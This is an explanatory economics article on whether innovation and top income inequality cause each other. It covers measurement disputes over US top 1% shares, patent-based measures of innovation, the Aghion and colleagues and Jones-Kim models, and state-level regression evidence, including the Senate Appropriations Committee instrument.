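# Innovation and top income inequality: does each cause the other?

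## What are top income shares and innovation, and how are they measured?

Top income inequality is the concentration of a country's income among its highest earners. Economists usually measure it by the share of all income that goes to the richest 1%. *Ten facts about inequality in advanced economies* (Chancel, 2019) reports that in Western Europe and North America, this share was around 17 to 20% in the early twentieth century, fell to about 8% by the 1970s and 1980s, and rose to between 10.5 and 20% by the late 2010s, with the United States at the upper end. The usual explanations for the rise include tax cuts, trade, the growth of finance and the bargaining power of executives. Another is innovation, the introduction of new or better products and ways of making them, but economists disagree about how much of the rise it explains.

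Innovation and top income inequality could each cause the other. A firm with a new product can charge high prices until rivals catch up, and much of the profit goes to owners and managers near the top of the income scale. Inequality may also change how much innovation there is. The prospect of a fortune can tempt people to start companies, and rich customers may buy things that nobody else can yet afford, but poverty can keep a talented child from becoming an inventor. The two effects can differ, even in sign, so innovation could raise top incomes in a country where inequality, on balance, holds innovation back. Knowing that innovative places have very rich people is not enough to establish either effect.

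### Income shares, the Gini coefficient and wealth

The top 1% income share is the fraction of all income received by the highest-earning 1% of people or tax units, before tax unless stated otherwise. A tax unit is a single person or a married couple, with any dependants, who file one tax return. A share of 15% means that the average income in the top 1% is fifteen times the average for the whole population.

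The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole income distribution and runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income. Chancel reports that the US Gini for pretax income rose from 0.46 in 1980 to 0.60 in 2016, and Western Europe's from 0.37 to 0.43.

The top income share and the Gini can move in opposite directions. For example, ten people might share a total income of 100, with the richest receiving 20 and the other nine receiving 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. If the richest person's income then rises to 28 and each of the others receives 8, the share of the top tenth rises from 20% to 28%, but the Gini for all ten falls from 0.29 to 0.18 because the other nine incomes are now equal. So one study can find that innovation raises the top share while another finds that it lowers the Gini or leaves it unchanged, and both can be right.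 A third measure, Pareto inequality, describes how unequal incomes are within the top group. *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (Jones and Kim, 2014) uses a formula in which a Pareto inequality of 0.5 corresponds to a top 1% share of 10%.

Income is what a person receives over a year, and wealth is what the person owns at a given moment, minus debts. Wealth is much more concentrated than income. The top 1% held 31.7% of US household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (FRED, 2026). That is well above any current estimate of the top 1%'s share of income.

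### How economists build a top share from tax records

Household surveys measure top incomes poorly. A sample of ordinary size includes few very rich people, and some of those refuse to answer or understate their income. Chancel reports that the average pretax income of the top 1% of Europeans is about €220,000 in surveys, but about €340,000 when measured with tax data and national accounts.

Tax records capture top incomes better because nearly every high earner has to file. Researchers rank the returns by income, add up the income of the top 1% of all tax units (counting those too poor to file), and divide by total income. Using this method, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate in *Income Inequality in the United States* that the US top 1% share rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019. Including capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares or other assets, it rose from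 10.0% to 21.1%. The United States generally taxes these gains only when the asset is sold, so a founder whose company doubles in value but who sells nothing has no capital gain on that year's return.

Auten and Splinter (2024) argue in *Income Inequality in the United States* that some of the recorded rise in top income shares comes from changes in tax law and marriage. Before 1986 the top tax rate was 50% for individuals and 46% for companies, so business owners had reason to leave profits inside the company, where they did not appear on a personal return. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top individual rate to 28%, below the new company rate of 34%. Many owners then switched to legal forms whose profits go straight onto the owner's return, and reported top incomes jumped. Auten and Splinter date a third of the 1962–2019 rise in the top share measured from tax returns to the years just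 before and after the reform. Marriage has also declined, mostly among people with low and middle incomes, so two people who would once have filed one return now file two. This increases the number of tax units, so the top 1% includes more of them and its share rises even if nobody's income has changed.

Another problem is that tax returns now cover only about 60% of US national income. They leave out employers' health insurance payments, profits that companies retain, earnings inside pension funds, and income that is tax-exempt or hidden. Since the 2010s economists have therefore tried to estimate how all national income is divided, including the part missing from tax returns. The World Inequality Database does this for many countries. Its pretax measure includes retained company profits and the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes (Our World in Data, *Income share of the richest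 1% (before tax)*, 2026). It also counts pensions and unemployment benefits as income and deducts the contributions that pay for them.

After-tax measures subtract taxes and add government transfers, which lowers the top share. The top share also grows more slowly under these measures, because US transfers rose from 5% of national income in 1960 to 16% in 2019.

### The dispute over the American figures

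Two teams have estimated how US national income is distributed and reached very different results. One is the academic economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose series shaped the public debate on inequality. The other is Gerald Auten, who worked at the US Treasury, and David Splinter, who worked at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The after-tax levels below come from the Brookings primer *Measuring income inequality*, and the other figures come from the teams' own papers.

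| US top 1% share | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Pretax rise, 1979–2019 | about 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| After tax, 2019 | 15% | 9% |
| After-tax rise, 1979–2019 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

Neither side disputes that income on tax returns has become far more concentrated. They differ over who gets the rest, and the arithmetic is simple. Let Y be the income counted so far and S a new component, and let f be the fraction of S that goes to the top 1%. Then:

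new top share = (old top share × Y + f × S) / (Y + S)

Adding S raises the top share only if f is larger than the old share, so everything depends on f, which nobody observes directly.

The largest single disagreement concerns partnerships, a common form of private business in real estate, oil and law. US tax law lets them write off equipment and buildings faster than the assets wear out, so their taxable profit is smaller than their real profit. This gap grew from a negligible amount in 1980 to 2.2% of national income by 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign this untaxed profit to people who report partnership income or losses, which gives 65% of it to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter assign it in proportion to the write-offs on individual returns, which gives the top 1% only 11%, because most of those write-offs belong to sole proprietors such as self-employed drivers and small shopkeepers.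 Applied to 2.2% of national income, the 54-point difference changes the top 1%'s income share by 1.2 points. Partnerships and a similar disagreement over S-corporations, another kind of private company, together explain 41% of the difference in the pretax trend.

Piketty and colleagues have the better argument here. The top 1% receive 60 to 70% of the partnership income reported on tax returns, against about 15% of sole proprietors' income, and the untaxed part probably goes to much the same people. When they vary their assumptions, the top 1% still get between 55 and 72% of the untaxed part. Some doubt remains because no American register links businesses to their final owners.

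In the 2026 accounting, tax evasion explains only 5% of the difference between the teams' trends. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, had treated unreported income as the largest source of disagreement. The 2026 figure is smaller because the earlier comparison combined evasion with profits that the law exempts from tax.

Other differences are more a matter of definition. Auten and Splinter allocate half of public spending on defence, roads, schools and the like as an equal amount per person, about $4,500 each in 2019. Piketty and colleagues allocate it in proportion to income, which leaves income shares unchanged. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who thinks of after-tax income as money to spend will find the $4,500 strange.

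Auten and Splinter defended their results in a December 2023 reply, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), saying that alternative assumptions would change their top shares little. That reply predates the detailed criticism of how they treat partnerships. They also point to other studies that find modest increases, including the Congressional Budget Office's. Its before-tax top share, based on a somewhat different definition of income, rose 7 points between 1979 and 2019, from 9% to 16%, which is closer to their opponents' figure than to their own.

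In *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) compare the main published series and find that recent estimates of the top 1% share range from under 9% to almost 25%, depending on what counts as income. They do not say which series is right. Both teams find that the top 1% share of pretax income has risen since 1979, so that conclusion seems secure.

Auten and Splinter have extended their series to 2022. Their abstract, in The Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, reports that the share rose by another percentage point after 2019, both before and after tax. That puts the US pretax share at roughly 15% in 2022 by their method. If the rival series rose as much, it would be near 20%. Official data for 2024 cover the top 10% of households, whose share of personal income was 0.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, according to Equitable Growth's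 *U.S. income data for 2024* (2026).

Auten and Splinter's method of measuring top income shares leaves out some of the clearest cases of people who grew rich from new technology. It allocates companies' retained profits mainly by dividends, with a smaller weight on realized gains. Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Warren Buffett owned stakes whose pretax profits came to about $16 billion in 2019, or 0.1% of national income. Their companies paid no dividends and they sold few shares, so the method gives them almost none of that money.

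### Measures of innovation

Innovation is harder to count than income. Most studies start from patents, which give an inventor the right to exclude others from an invention for a limited time. Patent offices publish names, dates and addresses, so researchers can count patents by state and year over many decades. *Innovation and Top Income Inequality* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), a central study of American states, uses patents per inhabitant in each state and year.

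A simple count of patents gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. It also depends on what firms choose to patent. Drug companies patent nearly every important discovery, while a software company may keep its code secret and sell access to it, with few patents or none. Patent counts can therefore understate innovation in the places where software has made people rich. And when courts or legislators widen what counts as patentable, filings can surge without any increase in invention.

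Aghion and colleagues also account for patent quality by counting how often later patents cite a patent within five years of its application. A much-cited patent has probably influenced other inventors. But citation habits differ between fields, recent patents have had little time to be cited, and citation counts still leave out unpatented software.

Spending on research and development (R&D) can include the salaries of programmers who never file a patent. But it measures effort, so spending on a failed project counts the same as spending on a successful one. Small firms without a research budget often do not record it, and tax credits give larger firms a reason to label ordinary work as research.

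Economists can also estimate a patent's value in dollars from how much the owner's share price rises, relative to the market, in the days after the patent is granted. This works only for publicly traded companies, and economists have to guess how much investors already expected the patent. The estimate measures the patent's value to shareholders, including any gains from blocking competitors. This complicates studies of inequality because the rich own most shares, so a patent that scores highly on this measure has, almost by definition, made them richer.

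### How regressions try to separate cause from correlation

Aghion and colleagues plot patents per 1,000 Americans against the US top 1% share. Both are nearly flat until the early 1980s and then climb. This is weak evidence that either causes the other, because imports, computer use and executive pay also climbed.

A panel regression uses data on the same states over many years. In its simplest form it fits this equation:

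log(top share) = state effect + year effect + β × log(innovation) + controls + error

The state effect removes permanent differences between states, such as New York's position as a financial centre. The year effect removes changes common to all states. With both included, the regression tests whether a state's top share is unusually high when the state innovates more than is usual for it, compared with other states in the same year. Suppose patents per person rise by 20% in one state and 10% in another, while their top shares rise by 3% and 2%. The extra 10% in patents goes with an extra 1% in the top share, so β, the elasticity, is 0.1.

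Year effects also make the measurement dispute somewhat less important. The 1986 tax reform raised recorded top incomes across the whole country, and comparing states in the same year removes the part of the increase that they shared. But the increase may well have been larger in states with many private businesses, and the comparison does not remove that difference.

These effects also don't account for changes specific to one state at one time. For example, a local boom in finance could both raise top incomes and fund new ventures. Causation could also run the other way, with rising top incomes financing innovation. If patents are a noisy measure of innovation, the noise tends to pull β towards zero.

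To get around such problems, researchers use an instrumental variable, which is an outside influence on the supposed cause. Aghion and colleagues use seats on the US Senate's appropriations committee, which helps decide where federal money goes. When a state's senator gains a seat, more research money may flow to the state. They first estimate how much innovation changes with the seat, then test whether the top income share moves with that predicted part of innovation alone. Local booms don't bias the result, provided they don't affect who sits on the committee.

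The method assumes that the seat affects top incomes only through innovation, which nobody can fully test. If the senator also brings home building contracts that enrich local business owners, the estimate is wrong. Aghion and colleagues therefore add a second instrument, based on knowledge that spreads from other states, and find that the two are statistically consistent. This is reassuring, although two instruments with similar flaws could also give consistent results.

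Even a perfect instrument of this kind can be used to test only whether innovation changes top incomes. Testing whether inequality changes innovation requires an outside influence on inequality, which the Senate committee does not provide.

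## How can innovation raise or lower top incomes?

Economists use models to explain why innovation changes the top share and whether a newcomer's invention has the same effect as an established firm's, since even a sound estimate of β would not answer those questions. Two models have shaped the debate. Aghion and colleagues calculate how national income divides between the owners of firms and their workers, while Jones and Kim calculate how far incomes spread out among top earners. Both models build on creative destruction, the replacement of existing firms or products by new and better ones, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of newcomers.

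### How an innovation raises the owners' share

Aghion and colleagues divide the economy into many sectors, each with one leading firm and one owner. Everyone else works for a wage. An innovation lets a sector's workers make H times as much as before, and the sector's previous technology becomes available to rivals. A rival's costs are then H times the innovator's. The innovator charges the highest price that keeps rivals out, which is H times its cost. The mark-up, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, is therefore H. By the next period, rivals have copied part of the innovation. The mark-up drops to L, which is between 1 and H, and stays there until someone innovates in that sector again.

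Take H = 1.5 and L = 1.2. A fresh innovator sells for $1.50 what costs $1.00 in wages, so the owner keeps 50 cents, or a third of sales. After imitation the price is $1.20 and the owner keeps 20 cents, a sixth of sales. The difference is an innovation rent, the extra profit an innovator earns while rivals cannot match the innovation. Aghion and colleagues assume that customers spend the same amount in every sector, so the owners' share of all income is a simple average. If a fraction m of sectors has a fresh innovation, then:

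owners' share = m × (1 − 1/H) + (1 − m) × (1 − 1/L) = 1 − m/H − (1 − m)/L

If there are 99 workers for every owner, the owners are exactly the top 1%. Their share of income rises from 18.3% when 10% of sectors have fresh innovations to 21.7% when 30% do. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls from 81.7% to 78.3%.

Workers still gain, because their wages buy 3.7% more. In a sector without innovation, the price is 1.2 times the cost of production with the existing technology. When someone innovates, rivals can use that existing technology freely, so competition pushes the price down to the rivals' cost of production. The innovator profits by producing at an even lower cost. Each innovation therefore cuts the price in its sector by a sixth relative to wages, and when innovation occurs in an additional 20% of sectors, a wage buys 1.2^0.2 = 1.037 times as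 much. Owners' share of income goes up because their incomes rise by more, about 28%.

Faster innovation raises the owners' share of income only while it lasts. If the fraction of innovating sectors jumps from 10% to 30% for one period, the owners' share rises from 18.3% to 21.7%. When the fraction returns to 10%, imitation brings the share back to 18.3%. The better technology remains, so in the next period wages and owners' incomes are both 8.4% higher than they would have been without the burst. Workers therefore get a small part of the gain at first and their full proportion later.

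Broader patents limit how closely rivals can copy a product. In *How innovation and heterogenous human capital shape wealth and income inequality*, Spinesi (2026) uses a model fitted to US data and finds that their effect on inequality depends on how much patents are broadened and changes over time. Broader patents let a firm charge more, but the firm then sells less, which leaves room for new firms. A mild broadening raises the stock-market value of patented products, while a strong one lowers it. The mild broadening increases inequality at first because the rich own most of the assets. Over a longer period, it leaves inequality lower than the strong one does, because poorer households can build up more wealth when assets hold their value. Spinesi measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, so the result may not apply to the top 1%.

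### Research costs and displaced owners

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the heir to an existing firm can improve the firm's product (incumbent innovation), or a worker's child can invent something better and take over the sector (entrant innovation). Incumbents can sometimes block entrants by lobbying. Both kinds of innovation raise the owners' share in the formula above, but only entrant innovation increases social mobility, the chance that a child of low-income parents reaches a high income. That chance is small in the model because there are so few firms to take over. If entrants take over 10% of sectors in a generation, about one worker's child in a thousand becomes an owner.

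The formula leaves out what innovators spend on research. Once this is included, entrant innovation can lower the owners' share. With the mark-ups above, a successful entrant gains a third of the sector's sales and the displaced owner loses a sixth, so owners as a group gain a sixth. But entrants also pay for research, including failed attempts. Aghion and colleagues assume that research costs rise with the square of the chance of success, which means that entrants spend on average half of what they expect to gain, or about a sixth of sales. This offsets nearly all of the owners' gain, so more entry would barely change their net income as a share of output.

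If the innovation is smaller, with H at 1.3 instead of 1.5, a successful entrant gains 23.1% of the sector's sales, the displaced owner loses 16.7%, and research costs 11.1%. Owners as a group are then worse off by 4.7% of sales, so more entry shifts income towards workers. This cannot happen with incumbent innovation, because an incumbent who innovates displaces nobody and spends only half of the extra profit on research.

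The version without research costs is probably the better one to compare with tax data because, as Aghion and colleagues note, innovators usually earn their profits after they have paid for the research. A founder who spent ten poor years on a product and then became rich appears in the top 1% only in the rich years, and someone who tried and failed may never appear there.

Like innovation, a higher L raises the owners' share in this model, because it lets firms that have not innovated charge more.

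The model explains little of the inequality among the rich. Every owner earns one of two incomes, and in the example the higher is just twice the lower. Actual top incomes range from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to billions.

### How top incomes spread out

Top incomes approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of people above a given income falls by the same factor every time that income doubles. The richest tenth of any top group also receives the same share of the group's income, whichever group it is. If the top 1% receive a quarter of the income of the top 10%, then the top 0.1% receive a quarter of the income of the top 1%. A number between 0 and 1, called Pareto inequality, determines this share. Jones and Kim estimate that Pareto inequality for US wages rose from about 0.33 in the 1970s to about 0.55 by 2010, which corresponds to an increase in the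 share from 21% to 35%.

To explain where the pattern comes from, Jones and Kim start with a simple model. Everyone who becomes a top earner begins with the same income, y0, which then grows at a rate g per year on top of the general growth of incomes. Each year there is a constant risk d that someone with a newer idea takes a top earner's place, and the displaced earner goes back to an ordinary wage. Jones and Kim call top earners entrepreneurs, a term that includes authors, athletes, surgeons with a new technique and managers promoted for a breakthrough.

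The Pareto distribution follows in three steps:

1. After x years at the top, a person's income is y0 × e^(gx). It reaches a given level y after ln(y/y0)/g years.
2. With a constant risk d of displacement, the fraction of top earners who have lasted more than x years is e^(−dx).
3. The fraction who earn more than y is the fraction who have lasted long enough to reach y. This is e^(−d × ln(y/y0)/g), which equals (y/y0)^(−d/g).

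The last expression is a Pareto distribution with exponent d/g. Pareto inequality is the inverse of that exponent, or g/d. This ratio must be below 1, because otherwise average income would be infinite.

The top 1% share follows from the Pareto distribution of incomes. The income needed to be among the richest fraction p is y0 × p^(−g/d). The average income above any threshold is the threshold divided by 1 − g/d. Since y0 is the lowest income, the average over everyone is y0/(1 − g/d). The richest fraction p therefore receives p × p^(−g/d), or p^(1 − g/d), of all income. For the top 1%, p is 1/100, and the share is 100^(g/d − 1).

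| Growth of top incomes (g) | Displacement rate (d) | Pareto inequality (g/d) | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 4.6% |
| 8.25% | 15% | 0.55 | 12.6% |
| 8.25% | 30% | 0.275 | 3.5% |

The growth and displacement rates in the table are only illustrative, but the first two rows reproduce the American rise in Pareto inequality. The top shares are lower than those in tax data because the formula treats the entire population as one Pareto distribution, while only the upper part follows it. The 8-point rise is similar to the recorded one.

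A modest change in income growth has such a large effect because it compounds over a career. With a displacement rate of 15% a year, one top earner in 20 goes 20 years without being displaced. By then, that person earns 2.7 times their starting income if it grows at 5% a year, and 5.2 times if it grows at 8.25%. With a displacement rate of 30%, one in 400 lasts that long.

In Jones and Kim's full model, g depends on how much effort top earners choose to put into building their business and on how much that effort achieves. Their main example of a change that raises g is the World Wide Web, which lets a successful firm find customers much faster with the same effort. Less red tape also raises g. The displacement rate depends on how many people are looking for new ideas and on how often incumbents manage to block them. So top inequality can rise for a welcome reason, such as a useful new technology,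 or for an unwelcome one, such as better protection of established firms against competitors.

Jones and Kim also compare the model with records of individual incomes. The incomes of the fastest-growing top earners grew by about 24% a year around 1980, 30% around 1989 and 44% in the mid-1990s. The model uses these growth rates to calculate Pareto inequality of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.56, while the actual values were 0.33, 0.48 and 0.55. The first match is automatic, because Jones and Kim chose another parameter to produce it. The last growth rate comes from a different data source and covers only people aged 45 to 50, so part of the jump from 30% to 44% may be due to the change of data. Faster growth of top incomes could also have causes other than innovation. Jones and Kim treat the exercise as suggestive.

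The model can also reproduce the much smaller rise in France. Jones and Kim give France the same technological improvement as the United States, but assume that French incumbents went from blocking 35% of new ideas to blocking 25%, and that fast-growing French entrepreneurs lost their momentum sooner. They picked these numbers to fit the French data, so the match shows only that more creative destruction could have held inequality down. They also try lower taxes, represented as a smaller loss of entrepreneurs' time. To match the American rise, that loss would have to fall from 35% to 3.8% of their time, which Jones and Kim consider implausible.

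### Skill and superstars

A more familiar explanation of inequality is that new technology has made skilled work more valuable. By itself this does not change Pareto inequality. Jones and Kim write the income of a highly skilled person as:

income = w × skill^a

Here w is the price of a unit of skill, and a determines how steeply income rises with skill. If w doubles, every skilled person's income doubles, so someone who earned five times as much as another skilled person still does. Inequality within the top group is unchanged, but the top 1% share of all income can rise because skilled people's incomes have grown relative to everyone else's. A higher w cannot explain why, in the American data, the incomes of the very rich have also grown relative to those of the merely rich.

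If income is proportional to skill raised to the power a, a higher a can widen the income gap between more and less skilled people. When a goes from 1 to 1.5, a person with four times the skill of another earns eight times as much instead of four. We then need to explain why income would rise more steeply with skill than it used to.

In his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars", the University of Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen argued that the best performers earn far more than the second-best because technology widens the market that one person can serve. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, Rosen began by observing that this gap exists even though most of the audience "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between the two.

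Imagine 100 towns, each with a 500-seat theatre and its own comedian. The best comedian can charge $22 a seat and the others $20, so the best earns $11,000 a night and the others earn $10,000 each. Then film arrives, and one performance can be shown in all 100 towns at almost no extra cost. People who slightly prefer the best comedian no longer have to settle for the local one. Even if tickets now cost only $2, the best comedian takes in $100,000 a night and most of the others lose their audience, although the comedians are as talented as before.

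Much of the gain from an innovation can go to people who use it rather than invent it, as the comedian in this example used film. A study that looked only at inventors' incomes would therefore miss part of the effect. Aghion and colleagues extend the argument to companies. They argue that as markets become more integrated, the most productive firms capture a larger share of income, and their owners and managers become richer.

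A wider market may also shorten careers at the top, because the next star can reach everyone just as quickly. In Jones and Kim's terms, it can raise both g and d. They make this point about globalization, which gives firms more customers abroad and more competitors at home. The effect on top inequality depends on which rate rises more.

### Why did top incomes rise so fast?

The formula g/d gives the level that Pareto inequality eventually reaches, but not how long it takes to get there. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) shows that this delay is a serious problem for the standard models, in which rich and poor draw their income growth from the same distribution. After a change that raises inequality, the income distribution in these models approaches its new shape only about as fast as people leave and others replace them. If 4% leave each year, the rate that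 Jones and Kim assume for exits unrelated to innovation, half the adjustment remains after 17 years, and incomes at the very top take even longer to adjust.

Very high incomes in these models result from many years of growth, so inequality changes slowly. If growth speeds up today, nobody will have had 30 years of the faster growth until 30 years from now. But the US top income share rose quickly after 1980, and some of the largest fortunes belong to people who were unknown ten years earlier. The same problem arises with companies. Gabaix and colleagues quote the economist Erzo Luttmer's remark that the standard model implies firms that are 750 years old. Adding sudden jumps in income makes the model more realistic in other ways but doesn't make inequality change faster.

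Gabaix and colleagues propose two solutions. One is "type dependence", which means that some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a while, so a few founders of fast-growing companies can reach the top within years. The other is "scale dependence", which means that some changes raise high incomes by a larger percentage than lower ones. A rise in the exponent a has this effect. If a goes from 1 to 1.2, someone who earned 10 times the base income now earns 16 times the base, and someone who earned 100 times now earns 251 times. Top inequality then jumps at once. Rosen's superstars are a good example of scale dependence.

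Jones and Kim adopted type dependence in their full model, where some new entrepreneurs start in a phase of very fast growth. About half of those in this phase leave it within a year, so most of the distribution settles down within a few years, though the far upper tail can take longer.

This solves the problem of speed, but inequality then depends heavily on how long the fast phase lasts. If people drop out of it at a 10% higher rate, Pareto inequality falls by about 10%. Jones and Kim could not estimate the rate because their data follow individuals for too short a time, so they chose the value that fits inequality around 1980. Ordinary year-to-year luck has much less effect. Removing it completely would lower Pareto inequality only from 0.556 to 0.539.

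### Why the two models disagree about newcomers

Aghion and colleagues expect entrant innovation to raise the top income share, at least before research costs. Jones and Kim expect it to reduce top income inequality. They disagree because they make different assumptions about mark-ups and about how people become rich.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, an entrant with a mark-up of 1.5 replaces an owner whose mark-up has shrunk to 1.2. This doubles profit as a share of the sector's sales and moves income from workers to owners. It doesn't eliminate a large fortune, because the displaced owner had not become richer by being in business for a long time.

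In Jones and Kim's model, all entrepreneurs, including newcomers, have the same mark-up. With the values used in the paper, the mark-up is always 1.5, and entrepreneurs as a group always receive a third of output. Entry therefore cannot shift income from workers to entrepreneurs. But an entrepreneur's income grows over time, and entry shortens the time it has to grow.

In the simple version of Jones and Kim's model, a newcomer starts at the bottom. In the full version, a newcomer who displaces an entrepreneur through a new idea takes over the product at the quality the entrepreneur had reached, and so immediately earns a similar income. This replacement leaves the income distribution unchanged. Entry lowers inequality only because entrepreneurs who expect to lose their business sooner put less effort into building it. As Aghion and colleagues point out, an unexpected increase in entry would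 therefore have no effect on inequality in the full model.

Jones and Kim make this assumption mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, but it considerably weakens the effect of entry. With their baseline values, doubling the rate of creative destruction from 6% to 12% a year lowers Pareto inequality from 0.47 to 0.40. By the formula for the top share, that share falls from 8.7% to 6.3%. In the simple version, doubling the displacement rate halves Pareto inequality.

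The two predictions can both be true because they concern different things. A wave of new firms could raise the share of income that goes to owners as a group while making incomes among those owners more equal. The predictions also agree in one case that Aghion and colleagues consider. When a new innovation is only slightly more profitable than an old one and research costs are taken into account, entry reduces inequality in their model too.

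For this reason, a positive correlation between patents and top incomes would not refute Jones and Kim's model. They suggest two ways it could arise even if newcomers reduce inequality. Many patents protect improvements that incumbents make to their own products, and such improvements raise g. Information technology may also have led to many new patents while helping successful firms grow. Telling the models apart would require separating newcomers' patents from those of incumbents.

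### A model with both kinds of innovation

*A Schumpeterian exploration of Gini and top/bottom income shares* (Haruyama, 2024) models an economy in which both new and existing firms do research. A new firm enters an industry with a certain number of products. Each product pays for one research project, and each successful project adds another product. A firm with 20 products therefore adds new ones ten times as fast as a firm with two, so all firms grow at the same average percentage rate. A firm keeps growing until a new firm innovates in its industry and makes all its products obsolete at once.

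Pareto inequality among the owners is then the rate of incumbent innovation divided by the rate of entrant innovation. If each year incumbents expand by 6% and entrants displace 12% of them, it is 0.5. This is the g/d of Jones and Kim, but here the growth of top incomes also comes from innovation. More innovation could therefore raise or lower inequality at the top, depending on whether it comes from incumbents or entrants.

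The rates of innovation by incumbents and entrants also affect each other. If research becomes cheaper for incumbents, entry rises too, because people who start a firm expect to become incumbents. But incumbent innovation rises more, so the top 1% income share goes up.

When research becomes cheaper for entrants, Pareto inequality falls, meaning incomes within the top group become more equal, but the top 1% share of total income may rise or fall. More owners start out with very small profits, which reduces the income of the lower groups and may therefore increase the top 1% share.

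Haruyama presents this uncertainty as a way to accommodate both earlier models, but it does so only in part. Innovating firms in Haruyama's model all charge the same mark-up, so entrants do not raise the top income share in the way Aghion and colleagues describe. The model also uses the distribution of business profits to represent everybody's income, although most people live on wages.

Haruyama then fits the model to US data for 1981 to 2016. In this calculation, research became about 20% less productive for entrants and 17% less productive for incumbents. In the model, the fall in entrants' productivity meant that they innovated less, which weakened creative destruction and raised the top 1% share. Without that fall, the share would have been lower in 2016 than in 1981. The fall in incumbents' productivity held the top share down, and without it the share would have risen more than four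 times as much as it did.

The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. Haruyama calculates the contributions of six factors one at a time and expresses each as a fraction of the actual rise in the top 1% share. If the factors worked independently and explained the whole rise, the fractions would add up to 1, but they add up to −0.24. The effects depend so strongly on one another that no single fraction reliably measures how much its factor mattered. The directions of the effects are more credible because they follow from how the model works, with top incomes growing while incumbents keep innovating and no longer growing once a newcomer replaces them.

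## Do US states that innovate more become more unequal at the top?

The best-known test of these ideas is Aghion and colleagues' study of American states, published in 2019 after drafts in 2015 and 2016. They conclude that innovation goes with a higher top 1% income share, that at least part of this link is causal, and that innovation has no significant link with broad measures of inequality. The estimates changed between versions, and those that accompany the published article are in *Online Appendix for "Innovation and Top Income Inequality"* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018).

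### Comparing states over time

The study covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from the mid-1970s to the late 2000s. The income data come from federal tax returns and include realized capital gains. In the average state, the top 1% received 8.4% of income in 1975 and 20.4% in 2007. Aghion and colleagues assign each patent to the state where its inventor lives, and split patents with several inventors equally among them.

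The states with the most influential patents are not always the most unequal. In 2005 the top 1% received 33% of income in Nevada and 29% in Wyoming, but only 17% in Oregon. Oregon's patents drew twice as many citations per inhabitant as Nevada's and nearly eight times as many as those of Wyoming, where oil and mining dominate the economy. The regression removes permanent differences between states and compares how they changed over time. Between 1980 and 2005, citations per inhabitant grew 17-fold in Idaho, and the top 1% share rose from 7.7% to 18.1%. In West Virginia citations per inhabitant fell by 40%, and the top 1% share rose only from 9.5% to 15.0%.

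The regression lags innovation by two years, roughly the time the patent office takes to grant an application. The controls are GDP per person, population growth, unemployment, tax rates on capital and labour, and the shares of finance and government in the state's economy.

With all these controls, the elasticity of the top 1% share with respect to citations is 0.049. If citations per inhabitant double, the top share is 3.5% higher, for example 15.5% instead of 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08. With only state and year effects, the estimate is 0.039, so the result does not depend on the choice of controls. (The text of the 2016 draft says that a 1% increase in citations goes with a 0.3% higher top share. That is a slip, because the draft's own regression gives 0.03%.)

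For a simple count of patents, the elasticity is 0.031 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link is clearer when the count includes only the most-cited 5% or 1% of patents. This may be because only important inventions make people rich, or because a simple count is a noisier measure of innovation.

Two further results make it less likely that the link arises only from how patents work. Aghion and colleagues find an elasticity of 0.065 in states whose industries rely more on patents to protect their inventions and 0.034 in other states, as one would expect if patents measure innovation better in the first group. They also replace patents with the number of entrepreneurs per inhabitant, which is available for 34 states from 1988, and again find a positive link.

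### Could something else explain the link?

Large financial sectors do not seem to explain the link. The elasticity rises to 0.057 when Aghion and colleagues drop New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Massachusetts, the states with the largest financial sectors, and it hardly changes when they drop patents on financial methods. It falls to 0.031 when they control for how heavily a state's innovating industries depend on outside funding, and to 0.035 when they leave out patents from the computer and electronics industry. Easy credit and the computer boom may account for some of the link, but a good part of it remains.

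Rich and talented people may also move to innovative states. The elasticity is 0.040 when patents by inventors who worked in more than one state are excluded. This exclusion accounts for inventors who move, but not for investors or executives who do.

A harder problem is that a patent's profits go to its owners, who may live far from the inventor. Inventors in New York State produced 7.1% of patents applied for in 2000, but firms and other owners with addresses there held 11.6%. Aghion and colleagues reply that the inventor and the owner are usually in the same state. When they assign patents by the owner's address instead, the elasticity for citations halves to 0.025 but remains clearly positive.

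A company's shareholders may live in a different state from the company. In a VoxEU column on their 2015 draft, the economists argue that profits earned by people in other states make their estimate too low. This is plausible. If a Seattle company's inventions enrich shareholders in Florida, Florida's top income share rises even though the patents were produced elsewhere, which weakens the measured link between innovation and top income inequality.

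### Seats on the Senate Appropriations Committee

None of these checks rules out every local change, so Aghion and colleagues use two instruments. The first is the number of a state's senators on the Appropriations Committee three years before the innovation and five years before the top income share is measured.

Seats open when members die, retire or lose elections, and seniority weighs heavily in the choice of successors. This has little to do with how innovative a state is. Between 1970 and 2008, West Virginia had a senator on the committee in all 39 years, California in 14, and Virginia and Minnesota in none.

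With this instrument, the elasticity for citations is 0.185, so doubling citations would raise a top share of 15% to about 17%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.34.

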